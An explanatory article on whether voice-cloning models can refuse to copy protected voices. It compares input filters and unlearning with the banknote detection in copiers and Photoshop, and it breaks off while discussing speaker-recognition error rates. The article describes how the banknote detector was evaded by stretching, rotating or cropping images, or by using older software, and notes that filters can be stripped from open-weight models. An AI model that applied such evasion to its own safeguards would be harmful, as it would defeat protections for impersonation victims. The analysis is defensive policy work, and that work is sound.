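# Can generative models be built to refuse to clone protected voices?

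## How does a machine copy a voice, and what would it mean for it to refuse?

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech in a particular person's voice. Older systems needed long recordings of that person, but current ones work from a few seconds of audio, and anyone can use them by buying a cheap subscription or downloading a model. People who have lost the ability to speak use clones to talk in something like their former voice. Fraudsters use the same tools to pose as relatives, company executives and politicians.

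Laws and terms of service can forbid such impersonation, but with a built-in restriction the generator itself would refuse to copy a protected voice, whoever asked. Colour copiers and image editors have detected banknotes and blocked their reproduction for over two decades. A central bank can print a machine-readable pattern on its notes, however, while a voice has no such pattern, so a generator would usually have to recognise a protected person by how they sound alone.

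### From a short clip to new speech

The most important method here is zero-shot voice cloning, which copies a voice from a few seconds of audio without training the model on that person. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) describes a benign use of it, which is to improve speech recognition for people with dysarthria, a disorder that slurs speech, by generating extra speech from a single recording of each speaker.

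To clone a voice with VoiceBox, for example, a model that Meta designed, the user supplies a short recording (the reference clip) and a text for the clone to speak. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained their own copy of VoiceBox and tested it with three-second clips. Software converts the clip into a spectrogram, a grid recording how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, a hundred times a second. A three-second clip becomes 300 columns of 80 numbers. A small network then estimates how long each speech sound in the new text should last, which sets the length of the blank stretch of spectrogram that the model has to fill.

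The main network fills that stretch with random noise and turns the noise into speech by small steps. In simplified form the rule is

dx/dt = v(x, t, y, c)

where x is the unfinished spectrogram, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished speech), y is the text and c is the reference clip. The network's whole job is to compute v, the direction in which the grid should change next. Kim and colleagues had it do so 32 times for each output. A last network, the vocoder, converts the finished spectrogram into a sound wave.

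VoiceBox takes the voice directly from the audio context, continuing the clip much as a language model continues a sentence. Other systems first compress the clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from speech so that clips of the same person get similar numbers. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) used StyleTTS2 for their experiments, which belongs roughly to this second group. Its encoder summarises the clip's voice and speaking style, and later stages generate speech to fit the summary.

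The model doesn't look up a stored copy of the person in either design. Kim and colleagues used about 50,000 hours of audiobook recordings from some 7,000 readers to train a network to restore a hidden part of a recording from the text and the surrounding sound. A network that does this well for thousands of readers has learned how voices differ in general, in pitch, timbre, accent and so on. It has learned a kind of space in which every possible voice is a point, and a clip from a stranger picks out one more point. When Kim and colleagues gave the model text without a clip, it still produced speech, in a voice that varied with the starting noise.

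To test this directly, they removed ten readers from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The average likeness between those readers and their clones fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, on a scale where two genuine recordings of one person average 0.66. So deleting someone's recordings from the training data does very little to protect them. A refusal also has to be added on purpose, which requires some information about the protected person that an ordinary model doesn't need.

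Voice conversion and fine-tuning can also copy a voice. Voice conversion takes speech and returns the same words in another voice, keeping much of the original timing and intonation. Fast versions can run during a live call. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, in this case on recordings of one person. It takes more recordings and effort, but it stores the voice in the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so the model may not need a reference clip afterwards. If it doesn't, a safeguard that inspects reference clips would not prevent the cloning.

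### Measuring likeness

To refuse a protected voice, software needs some way of telling that two recordings come from the same person. The usual tool is the similarity score, which is the cosine of the angle between two speaker embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the voices are more alike. What counts as high has to be measured. Kim and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of clips in which both came from the same speaker, and 100 in which the speakers differed. Same-speaker pairs averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. Different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17.

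Clones of people outside the training data scored 0.65 against their reference clips, so by this measure a clone was about as close to the person as another genuine recording would be. On a five-point scale of similarity to the reference clip, 25 listeners gave the clones 4.47 and genuine recordings 3.70. The clones probably scored higher because listeners were instructed to consider background noise and acoustic conditions, which a clone tends to reproduce from the clip.

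The averages of 0.09 and 0.66 are far apart, but a quarter of the pairs fall above the middle range and a quarter fall below it. Any cutoff will produce some false blocks, where the system refuses a clip that does not come from a protected speaker, and some misses, where it lets a protected voice through. Kim and colleagues warn that protecting one person could take a useful tool away from others who sound similar.

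Similarity scores from different networks cannot be compared, so each score has to be interpreted against same-speaker and different-speaker scores from the same network. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the clones from one system average 0.944, 0.866 or 0.766 against the same reference speakers, depending on which of three networks computes the score. In experiments by Lertpetchpun and colleagues, an unmodified model's clones scored about 0.9 against the person copied and 0.68 on average against other people in the test. On the network that Kim and colleagues used, 0.68 would be an ordinary score for two recordings of the same speaker. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used their network's default cutoff of 0.86 for "same person". On Kim and colleagues' network, that cutoff would miss more than three quarters of genuine matches.

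### Listeners, losses and two kinds of user

Refusal matters more because people mostly cannot tell reliably that a voice is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different speakers chosen to sound alike, so listeners were not simply answering "same person" every time.

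A separate group of 300 heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that clones can sound as real as human recordings, but they had stripped breaths and background noise from both, which removes some clues that a phone call might contain. Brief practice does not seem to help, according to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. The Barrington experiment is limited as a guide to fraud mainly because its listeners heard strangers. A mother who gets a supposed call from her son knows his voice far better, though she may also be frightened and on a bad line.

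The money lost to cloned voices is much harder to measure. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the yearly count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million. That total is not a measure of voice cloning losses, because it covers AI of every kind, including chatbots that write to victims. Investment scams account for $632 million of it. The category closest to voice cloning is the "distress" scam, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, with reported losses of a little over $5 million. Cloned voices are also used in investment fraud and in fake payment orders from company bosses, but the FBI does not report their share separately. The true losses from voice cloning are probably higher than those reported, since victims who believed the voice was real may never learn that software produced it.

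Voice cloning can do political as well as financial harm. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's cloned voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the audio, and that the magician used ElevenLabs, where instant cloning cost as little as $5 a month.

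A casual impersonator wants to make a prank or a fake celebrity clip, uses the most convenient service, and has little skill or patience for getting around safeguards. A determined fraudster expects to profit, and will try a second service, alter the clip, or run a model privately with its safeguards removed. The magician had a paying client, but he used the technology as a casual impersonator would. A block on Biden's voice would have stopped his first attempt, but we can't know whether he would have tried again.

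### Where a refusal could sit

A system can refuse by speaking the requested text in somebody else's voice instead of returning an error message. The effect for the protected person is much the same. Lertpetchpun and colleagues take this approach, as do Kim and colleagues, who add that the substitute voice should vary at random because a fixed disguise, such as a constant shift in pitch, would be easy to reverse.

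A company could build the refusal into the service around the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can ask for proof of consent, keep a list of people whose voices nobody may clone, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. It can also change its rules quickly. These controls work only if users have to go through the company, and they don't affect competitors with looser rules.

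An input filter is a narrower approach, in which a separate program checks the reference clip before the model runs. The program computes the clip's speaker embedding and compares it with a protected list, the stored embeddings of everyone the system should refuse. In the version that Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested, the filter substitutes a clip of another person if the reference clip's similarity to any protected recording scores above 0.86. Adding someone to the list is quick and doesn't change the model. But because the filter is separate, anyone who has a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

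That weakness is the main argument for putting the refusal in the model's weights. Speaker unlearning usually retrains the model so that it no longer reproduces chosen speakers but still copies everyone else. There is then no separate program to delete, and every copy of the model file includes the restriction. However, each change to the protected list may require more training, which could worsen the model's copies of other voices.

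The last possibility is to put the protection in the recording itself. A speaker, or a broadcaster acting for the speaker, could add a faint disturbance that spoils any clone made from the file, or an inaudible mark that generators are programmed to detect and treat as an instruction not to clone the voice. The disturbance works without the developer's help but has to survive compression, editing and deliberate cleaning, while the mark works only if developers agree to check for it. Neither protects recordings that are already public. A politician or an actor may have hundreds of hours of these, and a cloner needs three seconds.

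## How did copiers and image editors come to refuse banknotes?

Central banks first tried to protect banknotes by printing notes that copied badly. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) explains that the fine lines on a note turn into false patterns when a machine copies it at low resolution. This stopped working once copiers had higher resolution. As the European Central Bank (ECB) prepared to issue euro notes, its *Report on the Legal Protection of Banknotes in the European Union* (1999) warned that colour copiers and scanners could already make copies good enough to fool the public, and that even very fast progress in printing was unlikely to solve the problem. The alternative was to change the copying machines, which manufacturers had already started to do.

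### A mark that copiers can read

Since about 1996, many banknotes have carried a pattern of five small circles that makes some colour copiers refuse to reproduce them. A 1994 patent application suggests that Omron, a Japanese electronics company, designed the pattern and the method of detecting it. The central banks did not explain the pattern to the public. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, discovered it in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation because it resembled Orion and EUR is the currency code for the euro.

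Banknote designers usually hide the circles in the decoration. They were the heads of musical notes on the £20 note of the time, and the zeros in the small yellow 20s scattered across the $20 bill of 2003.

*Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) reproduces a slide in which Kuhn describes how a copier can find the pattern. The circles are 1 mm across and usually yellow, though some are green or orange. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so the yellow circles show up as dark spots in the blue part of a colour scan. A matched filter finds candidate circles by sliding a template of a circle across the image and scoring the fit at every point. The copier then checks whether five of the candidates form the right arrangement.

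Murdoch reports that on one copier the pattern was both necessary and sufficient for a refusal. The machine copied a banknote that lacked the circles and refused a sheet that was blank apart from them. A copier of this kind therefore doesn't need a list of currencies or their designs, whereas an input filter for voices needs a list of protected voices. The copier should even refuse a note that a central bank designs years after the machine left the factory, if the note carries the circles.

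Anyone else who wants to discourage copying can print the EURion constellation. In December 2025, people affected by a data breach at Harvard Pilgrim, a US health insurer, received settlement cheques with the mark on them.

### From copiers to personal computers

Adoption was fairly easy because central banks could reach nearly every copier manufacturer by negotiating with one trade association, the Japanese Business Machines Association. According to the ECB, Japanese companies made virtually all advanced colour copiers. In 1999, no EU country had a law requiring copiers to detect banknotes, but from May 1997 Singapore banned imports of copiers without an anti-counterfeiting device.

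Home computers were a bigger problem, because a counterfeiter could combine a scanner, an editing program and a printer from three different companies. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) countries responded in May 2000 by authorising a group of central banks to develop a system against counterfeiting by computer, according to the Bank for International Settlements announcement *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). Some of the work was older. Digimarc, an American digital watermarking company, had included a contract to develop a "Counterfeit Deterrence System" in its stock-market filings in November 1999.

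The working group soon sought partners, and Fraud Intelligence's *Making money*, an early trade press report, describes its talks with hardware and software companies. At that stage the BIS would not explain the technology, but a spokeswoman said that anyone who tried to copy a note would be "referred to a website". The group later became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), and its software became the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS).

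Adobe first included the CDS in Photoshop CS, released in October 2003. The central banks had asked the company not to publicise it, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*. By January 2004 customers had noticed that Photoshop would not open pictures of some banknotes, and on 9 January Adobe confirmed the reason. An Associated Press story from that day, reproduced in McCullagh's (2004) *Adobe bows to gvt pressure, includes banknote detection in Photoshop*, reported that the change had angered scores of customers. Adobe replied that honest customers would barely notice it.

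An Adobe spokesman also pointed out that the company was not the first to install the system. *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) lists other products that contained it, including Jasc's image editor Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software. The central banks officially announced the CDS in March 2004, five months after Photoshop CS went on sale.

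### What the software looks for

Researchers at first assumed that Photoshop detected the same circles as the copiers. Murdoch tested this by giving the software altered images. It accepted a section of a £10 note that contained every known example of the constellation on that note. When Murdoch extended the section by one column of pixels, the software refused it, and it still refused after Murdoch blanked out all the circles. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro also refused an image of part of a $20 bill that contained no constellation. The circles were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger a refusal.

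To test whether the programs measured the overall mix of colours, Murdoch made a tiled version of the $20 picture with the same mix. The software accepted it, which suggests that the colour mix alone did not trigger a refusal. A square 319 pixels wide from a scan of a £20 note, about 1.5% of the scan's area, could be enough for the software to detect the note. Murdoch and Laurie found that the system responded most strongly to areas with the kind of fine line printing that spoils low-resolution copies.

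The software opened ordinary pictures and refused unaltered banknotes quickly, but borderline images took a few seconds longer. Murdoch inferred from this that the detector runs a series of tests and adds up a score. The software refuses an image if its score is above an upper limit and opens it if the score is below a lower limit. Images that score in between get a slower and presumably more accurate test.

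To learn more, Murdoch and Laurie examined the code as it ran. They recorded the program's operations on different images and compared the recordings to see where they diverged. They reconstructed the process in outline:

1. The detector splits the image into segments and sharpens them.
2. It applies a frequency transform, which describes a segment as a combination of waves and gives the strength of each. A fine pattern that repeats across the paper, even one too faint to notice, shows up here as a few strong values.
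3. It compares each value with the average of its neighbours, which makes isolated peaks easier to find.
4. It converts the result from log-polar to ordinary coordinates.
5. It extracts two lists of numbers and compares their entries with fixed thresholds, 7.0 and 1.9.

The log-polar coordinates probably help the detector recognise notes scanned at an angle or enlarged. One axis is the angle and the other is the logarithm of the distance from the centre, so rotating or resizing the image shifts the pattern along an axis without changing its shape.

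These steps would suit a detector for a digital watermark, a faint signal spread through a design for software to find. Murdoch also found "DMRC", Digimarc's stock symbol, in the code, and news reports later confirmed that Digimarc had written it. If the CDS looks for a watermark, the software, like the copiers, depends on a signal that central banks deliberately put into their notes rather than on the general appearance of money.

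### Why the manufacturers agreed

The central banks asked very little of manufacturers. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman told Route Fifty that the code was free. The Fed had set aside $2.9 million for research on deterring counterfeiters in the 2003 financial year, so the public sector was paying at least part of the development cost. According to the CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its representatives also helped manufacturers install the system without noticeably affecting performance. The CBCDG says the software does not track users, and that independent tests confirmed this.

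It also helped that a few central banks were asking a few large manufacturers. A company could satisfy 27 central banks and printing authorities by installing one module, without negotiating with each of them or writing its own detector. Very few customers buy an image editor to copy money, so the company would lose little business by refusing.

The BIS says that manufacturers joined voluntarily because they recognised the harm that counterfeit money does to their customers and the public. This is the central banks' account of the manufacturers' motives, and the confidentiality agreements make it hard to check. The Fed would not say how many companies had adopted the system. The ECB had been asking for legislation since 1998, so some companies may have preferred a voluntary arrangement to a compulsory one.

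In return, the manufacturers had to accept software they could not inspect. According to Murdoch, neither Adobe nor Jasc received the source code or details of the algorithm. The secrecy made the system harder for counterfeiters to study, but it also kept Adobe from telling a customer exactly why Photoshop had refused a picture.

Adobe could still measure how often the finished software made mistakes. It said it had turned down earlier versions because they refused too many images that were not banknotes. Few of the pictures people open in Photoshop are banknotes, so even a low rate of false refusals could affect more customers than the correct refusals did. The version Adobe accepted seems more prone to missing banknotes than to refusing other images. Murdoch tried to make it refuse an image that was not a banknote and never succeeded. Adobe could insist on few false refusals because adoption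 was voluntary, even though a more lenient detector also lets more real banknotes through.

A correct detection can still block a lawful user. Advertisers and newspapers often print pictures of money, and the ECB found that every EU country except Italy allowed some reproduction in the late 1990s. Some national laws restricted the size of the copy, some allowed only one side of the note, and others depended on the purpose. An image editor can't reliably determine how a picture will be used. The central banks' solution was to refuse everyone and have the authorities supply approved images to people with a legitimate use.

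### The European attempt to make detection compulsory

In July 1998 the ECB recommended an EU law, together with an international convention, to require banknote detection in colour copiers and similar machines. Its 1999 report said that such a law would be difficult to draft and enforce, might quickly become obsolete, and would be "easy to overcome" for counterfeiters. The report suggested that the law would mainly show determination. It still recommended one alongside the voluntary agreements, partly to stop EU countries from adopting conflicting rules.

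The ECB returned to the idea in October 2003 with a public consultation, which closed on 19 December. According to the notice, which Murdoch and Laurie quote, the possible law would have covered equipment and software made, imported, distributed or sold in the EU. It would have applied to any product "capable of capturing images", of moving them into or out of a computer, or of manipulating or producing digital images "for the purposes of counterfeiting". The rule would have covered hardly any ordinary product if that last phrase limited all of it, but otherwise might have covered almost all general-purpose software. Murdoch and Laurie asked whether it would apply to the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), to the programming language Perl, or to GCC, a tool that turns source code into working programs.

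Gerhard Schmid, a member of the European Parliament, then asked the European Commission in a written question whether it intended to make the CDS a compulsory security standard (Schmid, 2004, *Veiligheidsnormen voor beeldbewerking bij scans van bankbiljetten*). In June 2004 the Observer reported that EU legislation would be drafted by the end of the year. By then, the newspaper said, some printers would reproduce only an inch or so of a banknote, followed by the address of a website about the rules for copying money. In August the ECB was still pressing for EU rules that would bind manufacturers and importers, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*.

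The proposal does not appear to have become law. The new directive against counterfeiting that the EU adopted in 2014 dealt with criminal penalties and the handling of counterfeits, according to EUbusiness. The CBCDG describes adoption of the CDS as voluntary and says only that a number of countries are considering legislation. The ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025), on the funding of EU action against counterfeiting, describes deterrence systems as technologies that the CBCDG "supports and uses" and mentions no legal duty on manufacturers.

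Free software would have been one of the main obstacles. GIMP, a free image editor, is licensed under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes the program to make its source code available. The CDS was secret, so GIMP's developers could not lawfully have built it into the program. If the central banks had published the code, users could have deleted it. In *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature*, the journalist McCullagh (2004), who had reproduced the Observer's report, expected that users could switch off the detector when compiling GIMP. McCullagh added that the developers might live outside Europe and ignore its laws.

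Murdoch and Laurie noted that this might not matter if the aim was only to stop casual counterfeiters, and most users would never edit a program's source code. But only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the altered version. The same problem arises with AI models whose weights are public. The law would also have been easiest to enforce against large companies such as Adobe, but they were already installing the CDS without it. The law's main effect would have been on companies that had declined and on free software, where enforcement looked least practical.

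### The scheme in 2026

The voluntary system has continued to grow, and the CBCDG now lists 36 members, up from 27 in 2004. They include the ECB and come from 35 countries. Croatia, Latvia, Lithuania and South Africa are among the more recent additions. Digimarc's current agreement with the group runs to the end of 2029. China and India are not members, although their banknotes carry their own five-ring pattern to deter photocopying.

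## How was banknote detection got round, and did it reduce counterfeiting?

Photoshop users began finding ways round the banknote detector almost as soon as they learned about it. A Wired article from the time called it "little more than a speed bump", according to an extract that a reader posted under *Photoshop and Currency*, a 2004 blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Murdoch's tests from the same year show more precisely what the detector could withstand.

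### How much an image had to change

Murdoch started with a section of a £20 note that the software refused, and looked for the smallest distortion of each kind that would make the software accept it. Stretching the picture by about 10% in one direction, shrinking it by a fifth, or rotating it by about 11 degrees was enough. Losing detail through compression had much less effect than these modest changes. The JPEG quality setting, which normally goes up to 100, had to fall to 13, low enough to damage the picture visibly.

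These results probably understate how well the detector worked in ordinary use. A whole banknote contains many areas that can trigger a refusal, and a distortion that hides one of them might not hide those the software detects most strongly.

The smallest changes worked on images that were already borderline. Photoshop refused a picture of part of a $20 bill, but accepted it once Murdoch had cropped off the black border. A commenter on the Princeton blog drew a black mark on the Treasury seal in the same picture. Photoshop still refused it when the mark was five pixels in size, but opened it when the mark was eight. Any detector with a cutoff will have cases like this, and they are weak evidence of how it treats a complete note. Because Adobe demanded few false refusals, some misses were also likely.

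### Other ways round

Altering an image took some trial and error, but users could also avoid the detector by using an older or different program. Photoshop 7, the version before Photoshop CS, opened the picture that CS blocked, and GIMP had no detector. The older version lacked new features, which mattered to professional designers but hardly to someone who only wanted to print a banknote.

Removing the check from the program took more skill. Murdoch expected the detection code to be hard to analyse, but thought it would be comparatively easy to make Photoshop skip it. Another commenter on the Princeton blog predicted that a skilled programmer would first write a crude patch, and that eventually anyone would be able to remove the protection with a click on a web page.

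Professional counterfeiters could mostly ignore the system, because a traditional printing press doesn't check what it prints.

### The cost to lawful users

Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer, had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes, but Photoshop CS blocked him anyway. According to The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users*, Adobe's support staff first told him he shouldn't scan banknotes for any reason. They then suggested he ask the Bank of England for special notes that Photoshop would accept, but the Bank knew nothing about such notes. The central banks' plan to supply approved images to lawful users did not work in Sheldon's case.

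Other users had a weaker claim because, as the Princeton post pointed out, US law allowed only one-sided pictures of the currency, at a size substantially different from the real notes, and required people to destroy all copies after their final use. Even so, Techdirt's *Image Software Currency Detector Pretty Much Useless* argued that counterfeiters would keep trying after the first refusal, while people with legitimate projects would have to spend time getting round a restriction that was not meant for them.

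A printer could also respond to a suspicious document without refusing to print it. Herley, Vora and Yang note in *Detection and Deterrence of Counterfeiting of Valuable Documents* that a more accurate detector takes longer to run, and that even one extra second per page would slow a printer considerably.

Their alternative was a test that needs very little computation, combined with a mild penalty. The printer would count the pixels in the particular green of US banknotes. Once a page had used a fifth of the amount in a $20 bill, the printer would start varying the shade, putting visible bands across a counterfeit. It could also shift the starting position of each page by up to 2.5 mm, so that the front and back of a fake note would not line up. In their example, a photograph with a lot of green showed no noticeable damage. The substitute voices that Kim and colleagues proposed are similar,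 but a false block would do more harm there, because a customer who gets the wrong voice can't use the result.

Some users worried more about what Adobe might block next. The first commenter on the Princeton post thought that Photoshop was recognising the seal on US notes, which nobody had designed to be detected by software. That would require a general image recogniser, and the commenter asked "what other images will they be asked to block in the future?" The Register reported fears that Adobe would later restrict copyrighted or sexually explicit material.

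The commenter was probably wrong about the technology. The Bank of Canada's *The Canadian Journey* (2010) says that a digital watermark in its notes stops most personal printers and scanners from copying them. A detector that looks for a watermark can't block an ordinary picture unless someone has added the mark to it. The worry applies much better to an input filter for voices, which would recognise people by how they sound, so whoever controlled the protected list could add anyone to it.

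### Counterfeiting before and after 2004

In the United States, the value of counterfeit notes rose after 2004, but the amount of genuine money rose faster. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) reports that people passed $43.4 million in counterfeits in fiscal year 2004 and $102 million in 2023. The Federal Reserve found 56.7 suspected counterfeits per million $100 notes processed in 1996, 21.1 in 2004 and 7.6 in 2023. The rate fell by almost two thirds in the eight years before the CDS could have had much effect, and by about the same proportion over the next 19 years. The $100 note is also a poor test of the CDS, because professionals make most of the counterfeits.

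In Europe, the immediate effect is no easier to see. The ECB's *Biannual information on the counterfeiting of the euro* (2005) counted about 594,000 counterfeits in 2004. With around 9 billion genuine notes in circulation, that was roughly 66 per million. The number of counterfeits changed little over the next three years, then rose to 666,000 in 2008, according to the ECB's *Biannual information on euro banknote counterfeiting* (2009), but the number of genuine notes had also grown by about a third since 2004. By 2025, counterfeits had fallen to 444,000, or 14 per million genuine notes, according to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026).

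Counterfeiting fell most sharply in Canada. The RCMP, the national police force, reported a rate of 470 counterfeits per million notes in 2004 and 133 in July 2007. By 2010 the rate was 35, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020).

How counterfeits are made is a better test, since the CDS only affects digital equipment. The table shows the share made with inkjet printers, laser printers and copiers.

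| Year | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | under 1% | – |
| 2002 | nearly 40% | 99% |
| 2005 | 54% | 99% |
| 2013 (US), 2014 (Canada) | nearly 60% | over 99% |
| 2024 | – | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 36% |

The US figures for 1995 and 2002 come from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Deterrence Fact Sheet*, those for 2005 from the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), and those for 2013 from Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014). They are not perfectly comparable, because the 1995 and 2002 figures count notes and the later ones measure their value. The early Canadian figures come from the RCMP, and the later ones are calculated from the counts in the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*.

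The digital share of counterfeits kept rising in the United States after 2004, and in Canada it was still above 99% a decade later. The Canadian share has fallen recently, mainly because counterfeits from offset presses rose from 201 in 2014 to 121,438 in 2025. Police seized most of the 2025 counterfeits before anyone could spend them, and a few large seizures can change the digital share for a whole year. Inkjet counterfeits fell from 44,128 in 2014 to 9,591 in 2024, but jumped to 67,678 in 2025.

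### Why the figures cannot isolate the detector

The United States began issuing a more secure series of notes in October 2003, the same month Adobe released Photoshop CS. Canada introduced notes with a holographic stripe and a watermark portrait in 2004. In its *Annual Report 2006*, the Bank of Canada attributed the fall in counterfeiting mainly to these notes and to police raids, and also mentioned stricter courts and better checks by shops. It did not list banknote detection in printers and software among the causes, although it said in the same report that its international partners were deploying such systems.

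Police work can have a large effect on counterfeiting because one gang may produce a large share of a country's fake notes. The Bank of Canada's *The prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* describes one operation in Windsor, Ontario, that put about 63,000 fake $100 notes into circulation before a seizure in July 2001. The US Secret Service also closed large operations abroad. Seizures of counterfeit dollars in foreign countries fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005.

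People now make fewer of their payments in cash, which gives counterfeiters fewer chances to spend fake notes. The Bank of England attributes the fall in British counterfeiting since 2019 partly to electronic payments, along with better notes, the withdrawal of paper notes and police action, according to Retail Insight Network's *UK counterfeit banknotes hit highest level in years*. But British counterfeits rose from 99,000 in 2024 to 200,000 in 2025 while the detection system was still in place (Retra, 2026).

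Central banks' counterfeiting rate can also be misleading because it is the number of counterfeits per million notes in circulation. If people keep more banknotes at home, the rate falls even if counterfeiting doesn't change. The value of Canadian notes in circulation rose from $65.1 billion in 2014 to $116.8 billion in 2024, according to the Bank of Canada (2025), even though card payments increased.

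A better study would compare similar places or products with and without the detector. But central banks introduced it internationally without disclosing every company that adopted it, and there is no public count of the attempts it blocked.

A simple model suggests that checks at the till may matter more than blocks in printers. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) compared two hypothetical features. One prevented 10% of attempts to make a counterfeit and 90% of attempts to spend it. The other prevented 90% of attempts to make one and 10% of attempts to spend it, and left three times as much counterfeit money in circulation. A feature that helps people recognise a fake can work every time the note changes hands, whereas a block on production acts once. The council chose the numbers for illustration and did not test the model on real data.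 Still, the result suggests a difficulty for protecting voices, since most listeners can't reliably recognise a clone.

### Did it at least stop casual copying?

Defenders of banknote detection usually argue that it only has to stop casual counterfeiters. The National Research Council wrote in 2007 that blocks in printers, scanners and software "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting", though a determined hacker could get past them. It gave no measurement of this deterrent effect.

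The council described a typical casual counterfeiter as a young adult, with a median age of perhaps 18, who prints a few notes at a time on home equipment and spends them personally or through friends. A detector in ordinary printers and software should affect this group more than any other. If it had stopped most of them, the share of counterfeits made on home equipment should have fallen after 2004, other things being equal. Instead, that share rose in the United States and did not change in Canada for at least ten years. In 2023, nearly 90% of US counterfeits in denominations of $20 and below were still of low quality, and Judson says people typically make such notes with inkjet printers or copiers.

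Amateurs could succeed with ordinary equipment. Nextgov describes a woman who pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 in fake bills over two years. She removed the ink from $5 bills and used a Hewlett-Packard printer to reprint them as $50 and $100 bills. Hewlett-Packard had put the CDS in some of its printer drivers by 2004, but the article does not say whether her printer's driver had it.

Colour copiers may be a more successful case. In 2005, toner-based machines, such as copiers and laser printers, produced $2.2 million of the counterfeits passed in the United States, compared with $29.2 million for inkjet printers. Copiers had been blocking banknote copying since about 1996, which could explain part of the difference, but inkjet printers were cheaper and far more common in homes. In Canada, the share of counterfeits made with toner rose from 10% in 2005 to 26% in 2007.

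The detector probably prevented some counterfeits, but the figures do not show that it made a large difference to the number of home-made notes. Someone who scanned a $20 bill out of curiosity and gave up when the software blocked the image might never have spent a fake note, and so would not have appeared in the statistics anyway. Home printers also improved so quickly that counterfeiting might have grown even more without the detector.

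### Dots that identify the printer

Many colour laser printers and copiers have a second safeguard, which helps police trace a counterfeit to the machine that printed it but doesn't block the printing. The machine covers every page with yellow dots about 0.1 mm across, which are barely visible to the naked eye. Their arrangement encodes the machine's serial number and often the date and time. One common pattern repeats about 150 times on an A4 sheet, so investigators can read it from a fragment.

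Xerox and Canon developed the dots in the mid-1980s, partly to calm fears that people would use colour copiers to counterfeit money. The public learned about them in October 2004, when Dutch police used them to track counterfeiters who had a Canon laser printer. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the Xerox pattern.

Because the printer marks every page with a code of yellow dots, it doesn't have to recognise banknotes and can't wrongly block a designer. Counterfeiters also get no error message to experiment with. However, the dots are a feature of colour laser machines, and most home-made counterfeits come from inkjets. The dots can also be used to trace people who have done nothing wrong, including whistleblowers who print documents for journalists. To protect such people, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released software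 in 2018 that hides the code by printing more yellow dots over it.

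## Can a filter recognise a protected voice before it is cloned?

An input filter has to compare each reference clip with recordings of the people it protects and estimate whether one of them is speaking, because a voice has no printed mark to look for.

### From enrolment to refusal

The filter works in four steps:

1. The operator enrols each protected speaker by running one or more recordings through a speaker recognition network and storing the embeddings on the protected list.
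2. When a user uploads a reference clip, the same network computes the clip's embedding.
3. The filter calculates the similarity score between the clip and every entry on the list, and keeps the highest score.
4. If that score is above a cutoff, the filter refuses the request or substitutes another voice. Otherwise it passes the clip to the generator.

The comparisons need very little computing power. An embedding often has 192 or 256 numbers, so checking a clip against 10,000 entries takes fewer than three million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few milliseconds.

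The operator can average all of a person's embeddings into one entry, which evens out the differences between recordings, or keep every recording as a separate entry, as Lertpetchpun and colleagues did. Separate entries cover more of the ways a person can sound, but also give strangers more chances to match.

Researchers call this task open-set identification, because many of the speakers are not on the list. *VoxBlink2* (2024) notes that there has been little work on it, and sets up tests with one, three or five enrolment clips per person. Most published error rates come from speaker verification, the simpler task of deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker.

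### How often speaker recognition is wrong

Raising the cutoff causes fewer false blocks but more misses. Researchers usually summarise a network by its equal error rate, the error rate at the cutoff where both kinds of mistake occur at the same rate. A network with an equal error rate of 1% rejects 1% of same-speaker pairs and accepts 1% of different-speaker pairs at that cutoff.

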